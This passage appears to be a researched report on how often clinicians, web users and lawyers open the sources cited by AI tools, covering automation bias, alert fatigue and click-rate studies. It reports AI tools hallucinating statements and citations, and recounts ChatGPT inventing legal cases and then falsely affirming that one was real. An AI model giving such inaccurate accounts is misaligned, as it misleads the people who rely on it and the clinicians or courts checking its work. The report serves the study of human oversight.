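In practice, the effects of workload, familiarity with the patients, and familiarity with the tool are hard to separate. A hospitalist who starts on a ward on Monday has a full list of patients she doesn't know. By Friday she knows them and has used the tool for another week. If the log shows fewer opened links on Friday, any of the three factors could be the reason.

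### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists studied the first two conditions in pilots and plant operators long before hospitals had language models. They distinguish automation bias, which concerns decisions, from complacency, which means watching an automated process too little because it usually works. A clinician who stops opening source links after a month with no apparent errors shows complacency, and one who accepts "moderate" without opening the link because it is in the summary shows automation bias.

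In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and explained both as effects of attention. They found complacency when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They had to step in when the system missed a fault. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability soon missed many more of its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, volunteers caught nearly all the failures, whether the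 system's reliability was constant or varied.

If this carries over to chart summaries, the danger is greatest when a busy clinician uses a tool that behaves the same way every day. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) applies the research to medicine in much the same terms and adds a third condition, listing the end of a shift among the times when people are least likely to catch a system's errors.

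Reading a summary differs from watching gauges, however. A later review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), found automation bias even in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the machine's advice was hard to verify. Lyell and Coiera connect the bias with mental load in general, which can come from one difficult check as easily as from several tasks at once.

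That conclusion supports using source links, since a link that opens the right line makes a statement much easier to verify. It also implies that, even without interruptions, a clinician may accept a wrong statement if checking it means piecing together several notes.

### A log of opened drug references

The closest test of these ideas in medicine recorded whether people opened a reference that would have exposed an error. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), 120 Australian medical students in their last two years prescribed for invented patients. One drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient. The prescribing software had a built-in drug handbook and logged which entries the students opened and for how long.

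In some scenarios the software raised a correct alert about the dangerous drug. In others it missed the danger and raised a false alarm about a safe drug, and in the rest the alerts were turned off. The researchers had warned the students that alerts could be wrong and told them to trust the handbook over the software whenever the two differed.

| Alerts | Opened the entry for the dangerous drug | Prescribed the dangerous drug |
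|---|---|---|
| Off | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| Correct | 44.2% | 8.3% |
| Missed the danger | 15.4% | 77.1% |

Nearly half the students looked the drug up when the alerts were off, compared with about one in six when the alerts were on but gave no warning about that drug. The students apparently took the lack of a warning to mean the drug was safe. In those same scenarios, 48.9% opened the entry for the drug that had set off the false alarm, so students were willing to check, but tended to check the drug the software had flagged.

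A chart summary does not show which statements need checking. A wrong valve grade appears in the same typeface and with the same source marker as the correct statements around it, so it is more like the drug without an alarm than the drug with one.

Of the students who opened the handbook entry for the dangerous drug after the alert had missed it, 45.9% prescribed it anyway, compared with 82.8% of those who didn't look it up. Reading the entry may explain only part of this difference, because students who chose to look may have been more careful in general. The 45.9% figure also gives a rough idea of how often people miss what an opened source contains, though a handbook entry takes more interpretation than a line from a cardiology note.

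Lyell and colleagues also varied the amount of work. The short scenarios had three drugs, and the long ones had eight and more medical history to compare them against. Students who opened the handbook spent 33.6% of their time reading it in short scenarios and 19.5% in long ones. Because the long scenarios took about twice as long, this works out to roughly a minute of reading in each, or about 18 seconds per drug in the short scenarios and 8 seconds in the long ones. The estimate is crude because the typical durations include students who never opened the handbook. It suggests that students set aside a roughly fixed amount of time for checking, so they spent less on each drug when there were more of them.

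Yet the extra work did not clearly change whether the students opened the entry that mattered, and it did not lead to more overreliance errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found no effect of interruptions either. In another analysis, the students who missed the dangerous drug reported a lower mental load than those who caught it. Those who missed it seem to have put in less effort rather than been overwhelmed.

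These results weaken the simple explanation that clinicians skip checks because they are overloaded, but they don't refute it, because the students had no time limit and no other patients. The students' habits also differed a good deal; 34 opened the handbook in every scenario and 11 never opened it.

### Why rare errors make checking feel wasted

Overload and laziness aren't the only reasons to stop checking. A conscientious clinician can learn to stop from her own results.

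Suppose one statement in 50 is wrong, and a clinician checks five statements a day without knowing which are doubtful. She can expect 5 × 1/50 = 0.1 errors a day, or about one every ten working days. The chance that all 25 statements she checks in a five-day week are correct is (49/50)²⁵, or about 60%.

| Wrong among the statements checked | Average time between finds | Chance of a week without a find |
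|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2 days | 7% |
| 1 in 50 | 10 days | 60% |
| 1 in 200 | 40 days | 88% |

An error rate of one in 50 is plausible. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 50 doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences in AI-written notes, or about one in 68. The rate was probably higher in the chart summaries at Stanford. If each summary had 30 statements, even the corrected estimate of 0.8 unsupported statements per summary would mean that one in 38 statements was unsupported.

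The calculation assumes that she recognizes every error whose source she opens. If she misses 46% of them, as the students did, the average wait grows to between 18 and 19 days.

Suppose a clinician reads ten summaries a day with 20 statements each, and 2% of the statements are wrong. In ten days she reads 2,000 statements, 40 of them wrong. If she checks 50 and finds one error, the other 49 checks change nothing, and most of the 39 errors she misses leave no sign. She could easily conclude that the tool is safer than it is.

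As the tool gets more accurate, clinicians find fewer errors and are more likely to stop checking. If one check in 200 turns up an error, a clinician who makes about five checks a day would find one roughly every two months, and many would have stopped checking by then. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) cites research that found automation bias to be especially strong under time pressure and when the condition is rare, which fits this pattern.

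The first row of the table suggests that choosing which statements to check could help. A clinician who can pick statements five times as likely to be wrong as the average finds an error every other day with the same five checks, which is frequent enough to keep most people checking.

### What reminder logs show about clinicians under load

Pop-up reminders, like source links, make a small demand on clinicians' attention, and hospitals have years of data on how clinicians respond to them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analyzed EHR data from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for instance that a patient was due for a vaccine or a cholesterol test, mostly when they opened the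 patient's record. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of them.

Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, after adjustment for other differences between clinicians. This is a relative drop, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more.

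About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats.

Seeing more patients made no difference to how often clinicians accepted reminders. Those with an above-average number of visits accepted 21.8%, and those below the average accepted 20.6%. Ancker and colleagues conclude that acceptance depends on the complexity of the work and the repetition of reminders, not on the amount of work.

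That finding provides little evidence about busy shifts, however, because the study measured how busy clinicians were by their visits per year. By that measure, a part-time doctor who rushes through 25 patients every Tuesday would count as less busy than a full-time colleague with a comfortable schedule. The researchers acknowledge that they had no data on time pressure or interruptions. The study also compared clinicians with one another, so some unmeasured difference between them could explain part of the 30%. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more of the reminders, an odd result that suggests such a difference.

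Other research on volume is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial of public health messages in which each extra message per week lowered clinicians' odds of recalling the content by 41%. They also cite an influential review that found no relation across studies between the number of drug alerts clinicians received and the share they overrode. At one children's hospital, pharmacists overrode 93% of drug interaction alerts before the hospital removed the irrelevant ones and 86% afterward.

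Responding to a reminder and opening a source link are both optional clicks for someone who has other plans. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) explained why alerts that appear on opening a chart get dismissed: "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". A clinician who reads a summary just before a visit is in the same frame of mind.

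The differences between reminders and source links are at least as important as the similarities. A reminder interrupts clinicians and requires some action to clear it, while a link can be ignored without any effort. Ignoring a link also means relying on the software, whereas ignoring a reminder means overriding it. The 30% figure therefore can't be used as a forecast for links. But people probably do respond less to each link, as they do to each reminder, when there are many and most tell them nothing new. This would apply to a summary with 30 links, nearly all of which confirm what it says.

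The effect of repetition on reminders may also carry over to chart summaries. When clinicians had dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed 87.9% of its later appearances for the same patient, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. A summary for a returning patient repeats much of the previous one, and a clinician who checked the valve grade in March has a fair reason not to check it again in June. But the model writes each summary from scratch, so the June summary can contain an error that the March one did not. If the tool marked statements that had changed since the clinician last opened the chart, it would direct clinicians' attention to the few that need a second look.

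### Does checking fade over months?

Reminder studies conflict on whether responses decline with time alone. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found that responses peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Responses to two others rose for six months and then slowly declined, and responses to the remaining three showed no clear pattern. In an earlier randomized study that they cite, clinicians' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

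Six reminders are too few to rule out a gradual decline. Reminders are also a poor guide to how clinicians check summaries. Clinicians can tell whether a reminder is useful by reading it, but they learn how reliable a summary is only by checking it or when an error in it causes a problem.

No published study appears to have tracked over months how often clinicians open the sources of AI-written text, or compared busy shifts with quiet ones. In a related study from August 2026, Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial ambient scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. They did not measure how many of these failures a signing clinician would catch, and they call for a study that does so with clinicians reading at a realistic speed.

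In February 2026, people from industry, clinical practice, regulation and academia discussed TORTUS, an ambient scribe, at a workshop for AI Airlock, a medical AI program run by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes their concern about a "reliance bias paradox": as the scribe proves accurate, clinicians may come to rely on it and stop checking its notes by hand, so manual checking loses its value as a safeguard.

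The delegates raised this point in a discussion and had no measurements, and the document states that it is not MHRA policy. Complacency could do more harm with chart summaries than with a scribe's notes, because a doctor can check those notes against a fresh memory of the visit.

The warning still has some force under Britain's rules. Fox and colleagues explain that a scribe that summarizes a consultation does not count as a medical device there because a clinician is meant to review the summary. If clinicians review the summaries less over time, the same product will still not count as a medical device, even though the safeguard behind that status has weakened.

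### When less checking is reasonable

A clinician who checks less after six months may have learned that the tool can usually be trusted. Similarly, clinicians don't reread every laboratory result to check for printing errors. If a tool rarely makes mistakes, they could do more good by spending the checking time with patients.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely the statement is to be wrong, how much harm the error would do, and how long the check takes. If one statement in 50 is wrong, a clinician has to check 50 statements on average to find an error. Without links, that takes two hours at the VeriFact pace of 2.4 minutes per statement. With links that take ten seconds each to open and read, it takes a little over eight minutes. Those eight minutes are worth spending to find a missed drug reaction, but not to find a misdated knee operation. A sensible clinician would therefore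 check statements about drug reactions every time and the dates of old knee operations almost never.

Practice can also make checking faster. The physicians in the Boston heart failure study sped up over successive patients, although they may have been getting used to the questions as much as to the summaries.

Choosing the right links to check could matter more than checking quickly. The most important failures that Fox and colleagues found were concentrated in a few areas, including allergies and medications, physical examinations that never took place, and diagnoses that the doctor said aloud but were missing from the note. A clinician who knew this could open fewer links than a beginner and catch more failures.

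Users can't reliably learn such things from experience, though, because experience covers only the errors that someone noticed. Some of the scribes' errors were very plausible, such as an exact calendar date where the patient had said "yesterday", and a user who has accepted a hundred of those will not have learned to distrust dates.

Clinicians also cannot easily judge for themselves whether they have become skilled or careless. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. They felt more confident and less burdened with the AI, even when they had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

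Reviewers could use logs to distinguish the two explanations if they also judged whether the statements behind the opened links were correct. Suppose 2% of all statements are wrong, and the clinicians on a ward open 500 links in their first month with the tool. If they choose at random, ten of those statements are wrong. Six months later they open only 200 links. If ten of the 200 statements are wrong, the clinicians are opening fewer links for correct statements but just as many for wrong ones. If only four are wrong, they are checking less without choosing any better, and they no longer check six errors that they would have checked before. The comparison works only if the error rate and the number of summaries have stayed about the same.

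Measuring the effect of workload requires comparing the same clinician on busy and quiet days. A clinician who manages her time well would stop checking family history before she stopped checking drug doses. If both kinds of checks fall equally on busy days, she is probably skipping them without considering which matter most.

The hardest test of clinicians' trust would be a change in the tool. If a software update makes the summaries worse, clinicians whose trust rests on evidence should start opening more links, while complacent ones would carry on as before. Hospitals should not degrade real summaries to test this, but they could give experienced users a set of summaries for invented patients every few months, vary the number of errors between sets, and record how many errors users find before they notice the change.

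## How often users of AI search and legal research tools check citations

The hospitals discussed so far have not published how often clinicians open source links. Similar counts exist for users of websites, search engines and chatbots, and the largest covers more than a billion page views. Most of these users have no duty to check what they read, and a wrong answer usually does them little harm. Lawyers are more like clinicians because they are responsible for the documents they sign, but the evidence about lawyers comes mainly from court cases, which arise only when checking fails.

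### References on Wikipedia

*Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) recorded how readers of English Wikipedia used references over four weeks in March and April 2019, excluding editors and automated programs. Readers clicked at least one reference in 0.29% of views of pages with linked references, or about one in 300. The rate was 0.56% on computers and 0.13% on mobile devices.

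Even at this rate, Wikipedia's many readers clicked reference links more than 14 million times in one month, according to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on Wikipedia readers. The site has more than 35 million reference links, but 93% of the cited web addresses received no clicks in the month that Piccardi and colleagues studied.

On a computer, readers can hover over a footnote number to see the source's title and publisher. They did this for more than a second in 1.4% of page views, between two and three times as often as they opened a source.

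Readers clicked references more often on short articles and on low-quality ones. Among articles matched for topic, popularity and number of references, the average click rate was 0.68% for short articles and 0.27% for long ones. When an article grew substantially between October 2018 and April 2019, its click rate fell. Piccardi and colleagues take this as a sign that readers open references when the article lacks the information they want.

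Readers' choice of references also suggests curiosity more than doubt. They clicked more often on references about births, deaths, marriages and recent events than on those about careers and awards. But these preferences were weak. A statistical model that used the wording of the sentence and the reference predicted which of two references a reader had clicked only slightly better than chance.

Clinicians may have the same motive when they open a source link. If so, they would open each link less often in a longer, more complete summary, even if they trusted it no more than a short one. A hospital that lengthened its summaries and saw the opening rate drop could easily mistake the drop for complacency.

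### Sources in Google's AI summaries

Google places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the ordinary results of many searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports on 900 American adults who let an app record their browsing in March 2025. They clicked a cited source in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. Since 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources, the click rate for each link was probably around a third of a percent.

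Users also clicked ordinary results less often on pages with a summary (8% of visits) than on pages without one (15%). They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

Part of that gap could come from the searches themselves, because Google shows summaries more often for long queries and for questions. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the same browsing data and found that the gap remained after adjusting for these features and for differences between users. This doesn't prove that the summaries caused the gap, since a person who wants a quick fact might stop searching early even without a summary.

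The 1% is an estimate because the researchers could not see clicks directly. They counted a click when the next page a user visited matched one of the first three sources in the summary, so they missed clicks on later sources. They also collected the summaries in April, weeks after the searches, when Google may have cited different sources. However, they could have inflated the count by crediting the summary with the click whenever a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results. Even at twice the estimated rate, users would have opened a cited source in only one visit in 50.

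### Chatbots and research assistants

Chatbot users open outside pages more often than that, at least when counted per conversation. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked desktop computer use in American households from October 2024 to July 2025, while OpenAI was adding web search to ChatGPT. Users went from ChatGPT to an outside website in 5.4% of 409,133 sessions, and the monthly rate rose from about 2.6% to a peak near 6.7%. By comparison, 31.1% of Google queries led to an outside site.

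The 5.4% is an uncertain measure of how often people check citations. ChatGPT answered many questions without searching the web, and those answers may have had no links, so the rate for answers with sources must be higher. But some of the visits came from people who followed a link to use an online tool or buy something.

Users left for another site most often when they were also browsing pages for software developers (13.6% of sessions) or academic research (12.9%). People doing skilled work may care more about sources, or they may just need the linked page to finish the job, as a programmer needs a software manual.

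Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never went from it to an outside site, so about one in four did so at least once. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey by Ipsos in which one in four ChatGPT users also said they click through to links. The survey result is compatible with the lower 5.4% because it counts people rather than sessions.

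MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* describes a leaked OpenAI file that shows how often users clicked the links ChatGPT displayed. ChatGPT displayed links to one top-performing page 610,775 times, and users clicked them 4,238 times, or 0.69%. The highest click rate for any page in the file was 1.68%, and most pages had rates of 0.1% or below.

*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) covers the use of two tools from the Allen Institute for AI between February and August 2025. One, ScholarQA, answers a scientific question with a report that cites papers. Users clicked through to a cited paper in 5.5% of the reports that a language model judged high quality and 3.8% of those it judged low quality.

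| Source | Users | Unit counted | Share with a source or outside page opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Wikipedia readers | Page views | 0.29% |
| Pew Research Center | Google users shown an AI summary | Visits to a results page | 1% |
| MarTech | ChatGPT users | Displays of links to one popular page | 0.69% |
| Shi and colleagues | ChatGPT users | Sessions | 5.4% |
| Shi and colleagues | ChatGPT users | Households, over ten months | 25.6% |
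| Haddad and colleagues | ScholarQA users | Reports | 3.8% to 5.5% |

ScholarQA users could check a claim without opening the cited paper. Clicking a citation brings up a card with excerpts that support the sentence, much like the evidence cards in Duke's Scout. Users clicked on this evidence 27% more on their fourth question than on their first. Haddad and colleagues conclude that users learn they can verify claims this way.

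Physicians in Norway did the opposite, clicking fewer links with each new patient. Selection could explain some of the rise, because many people never asked a fourth question, and those who did may have been more careful from the start. These users also had a different reason to click, since a researcher who plans to cite a paper has to know what it says, while a physician can move on after confirming a diagnosis.

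### What citations do to readers who leave them closed

A citation can influence readers who never open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw answers with no citations, some with one and some with five. For some participants, the citations were web addresses taken at random from other people's questions.

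People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though they trusted answers with relevant citations most. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Readers apparently take a link as some evidence that the answer is sound.

Participants checked citations in 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. Ding and colleagues counted hovering over a citation to see its web address as a check, so a check does not mean that the participant read the source. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one, and those 83 checked citations in an average of about two of their ten answers.

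Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked. When the citations were random and participants had checked them, trust averaged 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Seeing an irrelevant address may have removed the benefit of a citation. But participants chose which answers to check, and those who already doubted an answer would be more likely both to check it and to rate it low.

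A mismatch would be harder to spot in a chart summary. A reader can sometimes tell from a web address that a source is unrelated, but a label such as "Cardiology note, March 12" looks right whether or not the note supports the statement, so the clinician has to open the note to check.

Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a larger experiment with 4,927 Americans, also found that reference links raised trust in AI answers, and that broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. The effect was clear for questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not statistically significant for questions about vaccine schedules or universal health care. Results for single topics rest on less data, so this is only weak evidence that citations raise trust less on medical subjects.

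The two experiments found opposite relationships between trust and clicking. Ding and colleagues found that people who checked citations trusted the answers less. Li and Aral found that people who trusted the AI more clicked more, though they spent less time on the results. Haddad and colleagues use clicks on papers as a sign of satisfaction, because users who click are more likely to come back. A rise in opened links at a hospital could therefore mean that clinicians have grown suspicious of the summaries or that they find them useful.

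These experiments also raise the possibility that source links reduce checking overall. Suppose that clinicians without links search the chart to check 5% of a summary's statements. Links make the summary look more reliable, so after the hospital adds them, clinicians check only 4%, opening the links for 3% and searching the chart for another 1%. The hospital would see clinicians using the links, but it would not know that checking had fallen unless it had measured checking before adding them.

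### Pointing and clicking

How an interface displays its sources affects what readers do with them. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 people to research a disputed topic, such as gene editing in human embryos, with a chatbot, look for credible and accurate information, and write a short essay. One group saw no sources, and the others saw them in one of four layouts.

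When the sources were always visible, participants moved the pointer over them an average of 26.7 times if they were below the answer and 24.0 times if they were beside it. When sources appeared only on request, the average was 3.8 for a list that had to be unfolded and 5.2 for a card that popped up over the citation. Some of the difference probably comes from accidental hovers, because a large card is easy to cross with the pointer and He and Liu set no minimum hover time.

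Participants rarely clicked on sources in any layout, averaging from 0.32 clicks each with the pop-up card to 0.85 with the folded list over at least four exchanges with the chatbot. Most participants opened no sources. The pop-up card showed the title, the website and a snippet of text, which may have been enough for many people.

Clinicians who get a preview, as one physician in the Boston heart failure study requested, may likewise feel no need to open the note. To include these checks, a hospital could count previews that stay open for at least a second, as Piccardi and colleagues did.

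People also open few sources when they are told to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess answers from nine chatbots. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for pointing at references and 12% for clicking them. The paper does not specify whether these are percentages of answers or of references. The sample is too small to rank the chatbots reliably. The questions were also fairly easy, such as why leaves change color in the fall, so students could have judged some answers from what they already knew.

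The test of phrase-level links by Kambhamettu and colleagues showed that lay readers catch far more errors when the matching passage is highlighted. In the last part of the test, participants spent five to ten minutes with their own medical notes, using the links as they wished. Even with a text that mattered to them personally, they used the links for purposes other than checking, including understanding difficult passages and finding their way around the note.

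In the same project, two physicians fully checked the summaries and links for part of the test and proposed corrections. Each summary and its source note, typically 150 and 300 words long, took them between 10 and 25 minutes. A clinician could not spend that long on the summary of a single note before a visit.

### Legal research tools with linked sources

Lawyers have used AI tools with linked sources for several years. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell products that search legal documents, write an answer and cite the documents they used. In principle, linking to real documents protects against invented cases, just as linking to real notes in a chart summary protects against invented notes.

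*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Varun Magesh and colleagues, tested AI legal research tools with more than 200 legal questions and reviewed the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the published version of the study found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, depending on the product, and Westlaw's had the highest rate.

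At the lower rate, a lawyer who asked ten questions had an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer (1 − 0.83¹⁰), assuming errors were independent. Everyday questions may have produced fewer errors, because the researchers wrote theirs partly to expose weaknesses. The rates also describe products from 2024, not what the companies sell now. UNC Law Library still cited the rates in June 2026, alongside a more recent example, the federal appeals court decision *United States v. Farris*.

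The study is still useful for its definition of an error, which includes a link to a real court decision that does not support the tool's claim. A lawyer who clicks the link, sees a real case and closes the window has confirmed only that the case exists. Similarly, a clinician who opens the cardiology note and sees that it concerns the right patient has not checked the summary's claim about the valve until she reads the line that grades it.

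### False citations in court

When lawyers fail to check citations, the errors sometimes become public in court decisions. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, collects decisions about AI-invented material, usually citations of nonexistent cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 cases in his database at the end of 2025. By October 10, 2026, the total had tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill.

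The best-known entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided on June 22, 2023. The airline Avianca had asked the court to dismiss Roberto Mata's injury claim, arguing that he had filed it too late. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer at Mata's law firm, used ChatGPT to look for earlier decisions that supported Mata's case, and it invented several. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief that cited them without looking them up.

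Avianca's lawyers then told the court they could not find the cases. When the judge ordered copies, Mata's lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also made up. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

Schwartz did try to check, but he asked the program that had produced the error. Clinicians who use a chat tool without links can make the same mistake by asking it where a fact came from. LoDuca relied on a colleague with long experience, which is a normal way to divide work and is also common in hospitals. For example, a physician who signs a discharge summary may assume that the resident who edited it has compared it with the chart.

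The penalty was widely publicized, but similar cases continued. Willison (2025), a software developer who had written about the Avianca case at the time, recalled naively hoping that the story would make other lawyers more careful. Some courts have since added a duty to check citations to their rules. UNC Law Library mentions a change to one state's rules that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited."

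Each invented case in the database is strong evidence that nobody checked that citation properly, because a lawyer who looked for the decision in a legal database would not find it. A clinician, by contrast, can open the right note and still misread it. The court record shows that professionals with a personal duty to check sometimes leave citations unopened, even when a search would take a minute or two.

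Charlotin's database does not show how often users check citations. In a passage quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin warns that it leaves out the wider set of fake citations. The database includes a case only if someone notices the problem, a court writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision.

If that happens to half of all filings with false citations, the 2,184 cases represent about 4,400 such filings, or about 44,000 if it happens to one in 20. Calculating a rate would also require the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI, including those in which they checked every citation and removed the false ones, and nobody keeps that count. The tripling is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect more use of AI, more suspicious judges or a better-known database.

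The cases also include people who represented themselves and have no professional training in checking citations, so the total is even weaker evidence about lawyers. A Stanford CIS analysis of the American filings left these people out.

Invented cases are probably overrepresented, too, because an opposing lawyer can discover one with a quick search, whereas someone has to read a real case closely to notice that its summary is distorted. An error in a chart summary with source links is more like a distorted summary of a real case than an invented case.

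### How far the findings apply to clinicians

Clinicians have better reasons to open a source than most web users, because they are responsible for the patient and may have to act on a statement in the summary within minutes. The source is also easier to reach. A Google user who clicks a citation leaves the page and may have to search a long article or hit a paywall. A good source link keeps the clinician in the same record and opens a familiar kind of document at the right line.

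There is some evidence that physicians click more. The Norwegian physicians opened an average of 2.9 links per chart review, while the essay writers in the experiment by He and Liu opened fewer than one source each. The physicians' reviews took somewhat longer, about 24 minutes compared with a typical 18 minutes for the essay writers' whole web session. But by the third patient, the physicians averaged 0.9 clicks, close to the highest average among the essay writers, so the difference may shrink quickly once a tool is no longer new.

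The web rates are therefore more likely to be too low for clinicians than too high, but they are not a firm minimum. They would also look lower than a hospital's figure for the share of summaries with at least one opened link, because each chart summary has so many links. If clinicians had a 0.69% chance of opening each link, the rate in the leaked ChatGPT file, there would be a 19% chance that they opened at least one link in a summary with 30 (1 − 0.9931³⁰).

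The trust experiments probably apply to clinicians better than the click rates do, because how people react to seeing a citation doesn't depend much on where the text appears. Clinicians' medical knowledge offers limited protection against plausible errors. How much citations affect clinicians' trust is unknown, since the participants in the experiments were members of the public who mostly asked about general topics.

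Court cases show that accountability alone does not ensure that people check citations, because lawyers who risked fines and public embarrassment still filed citations that nobody had looked up. But lawyers who use a general chatbot often have to search for each case in a separate database. Their failures are therefore more relevant to chart summaries without links, such as ChatEHR's first version, than to summaries that link directly to the source passage.

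Clinicians have less time than lawyers to check sources. A lawyer usually has days or weeks to prepare a brief and can set aside an hour to look up the cases. A clinician reading a summary between two appointments has a few minutes for the whole chart, and may have a dozen more summaries to read that day.

In court, lawyers also face an opponent who may check their citations. Avianca's lawyers had good reason to look up the decisions cited against their client, and the judge had reason to follow up. Expecting this scrutiny encourages lawyers to check citations before they file, and they learn from complaints which errors they missed. Nobody has that role in an ordinary clinic visit. A pharmacist may question a dose, and some countries require hospitals to let patients read their notes, so a patient might notice a wrong diagnosis. But pharmacists and patients usually see the prescription or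 note the clinician wrote, not the AI summary the clinician used.

An error that the clinician misses can also become harder to detect. If she copies an incorrect "moderate aortic stenosis" from the summary into her own note, the chart then contains a physician's statement that the disease is moderate. The next summary may cite that note, and a colleague who opens the link will find that the source matches the summary.
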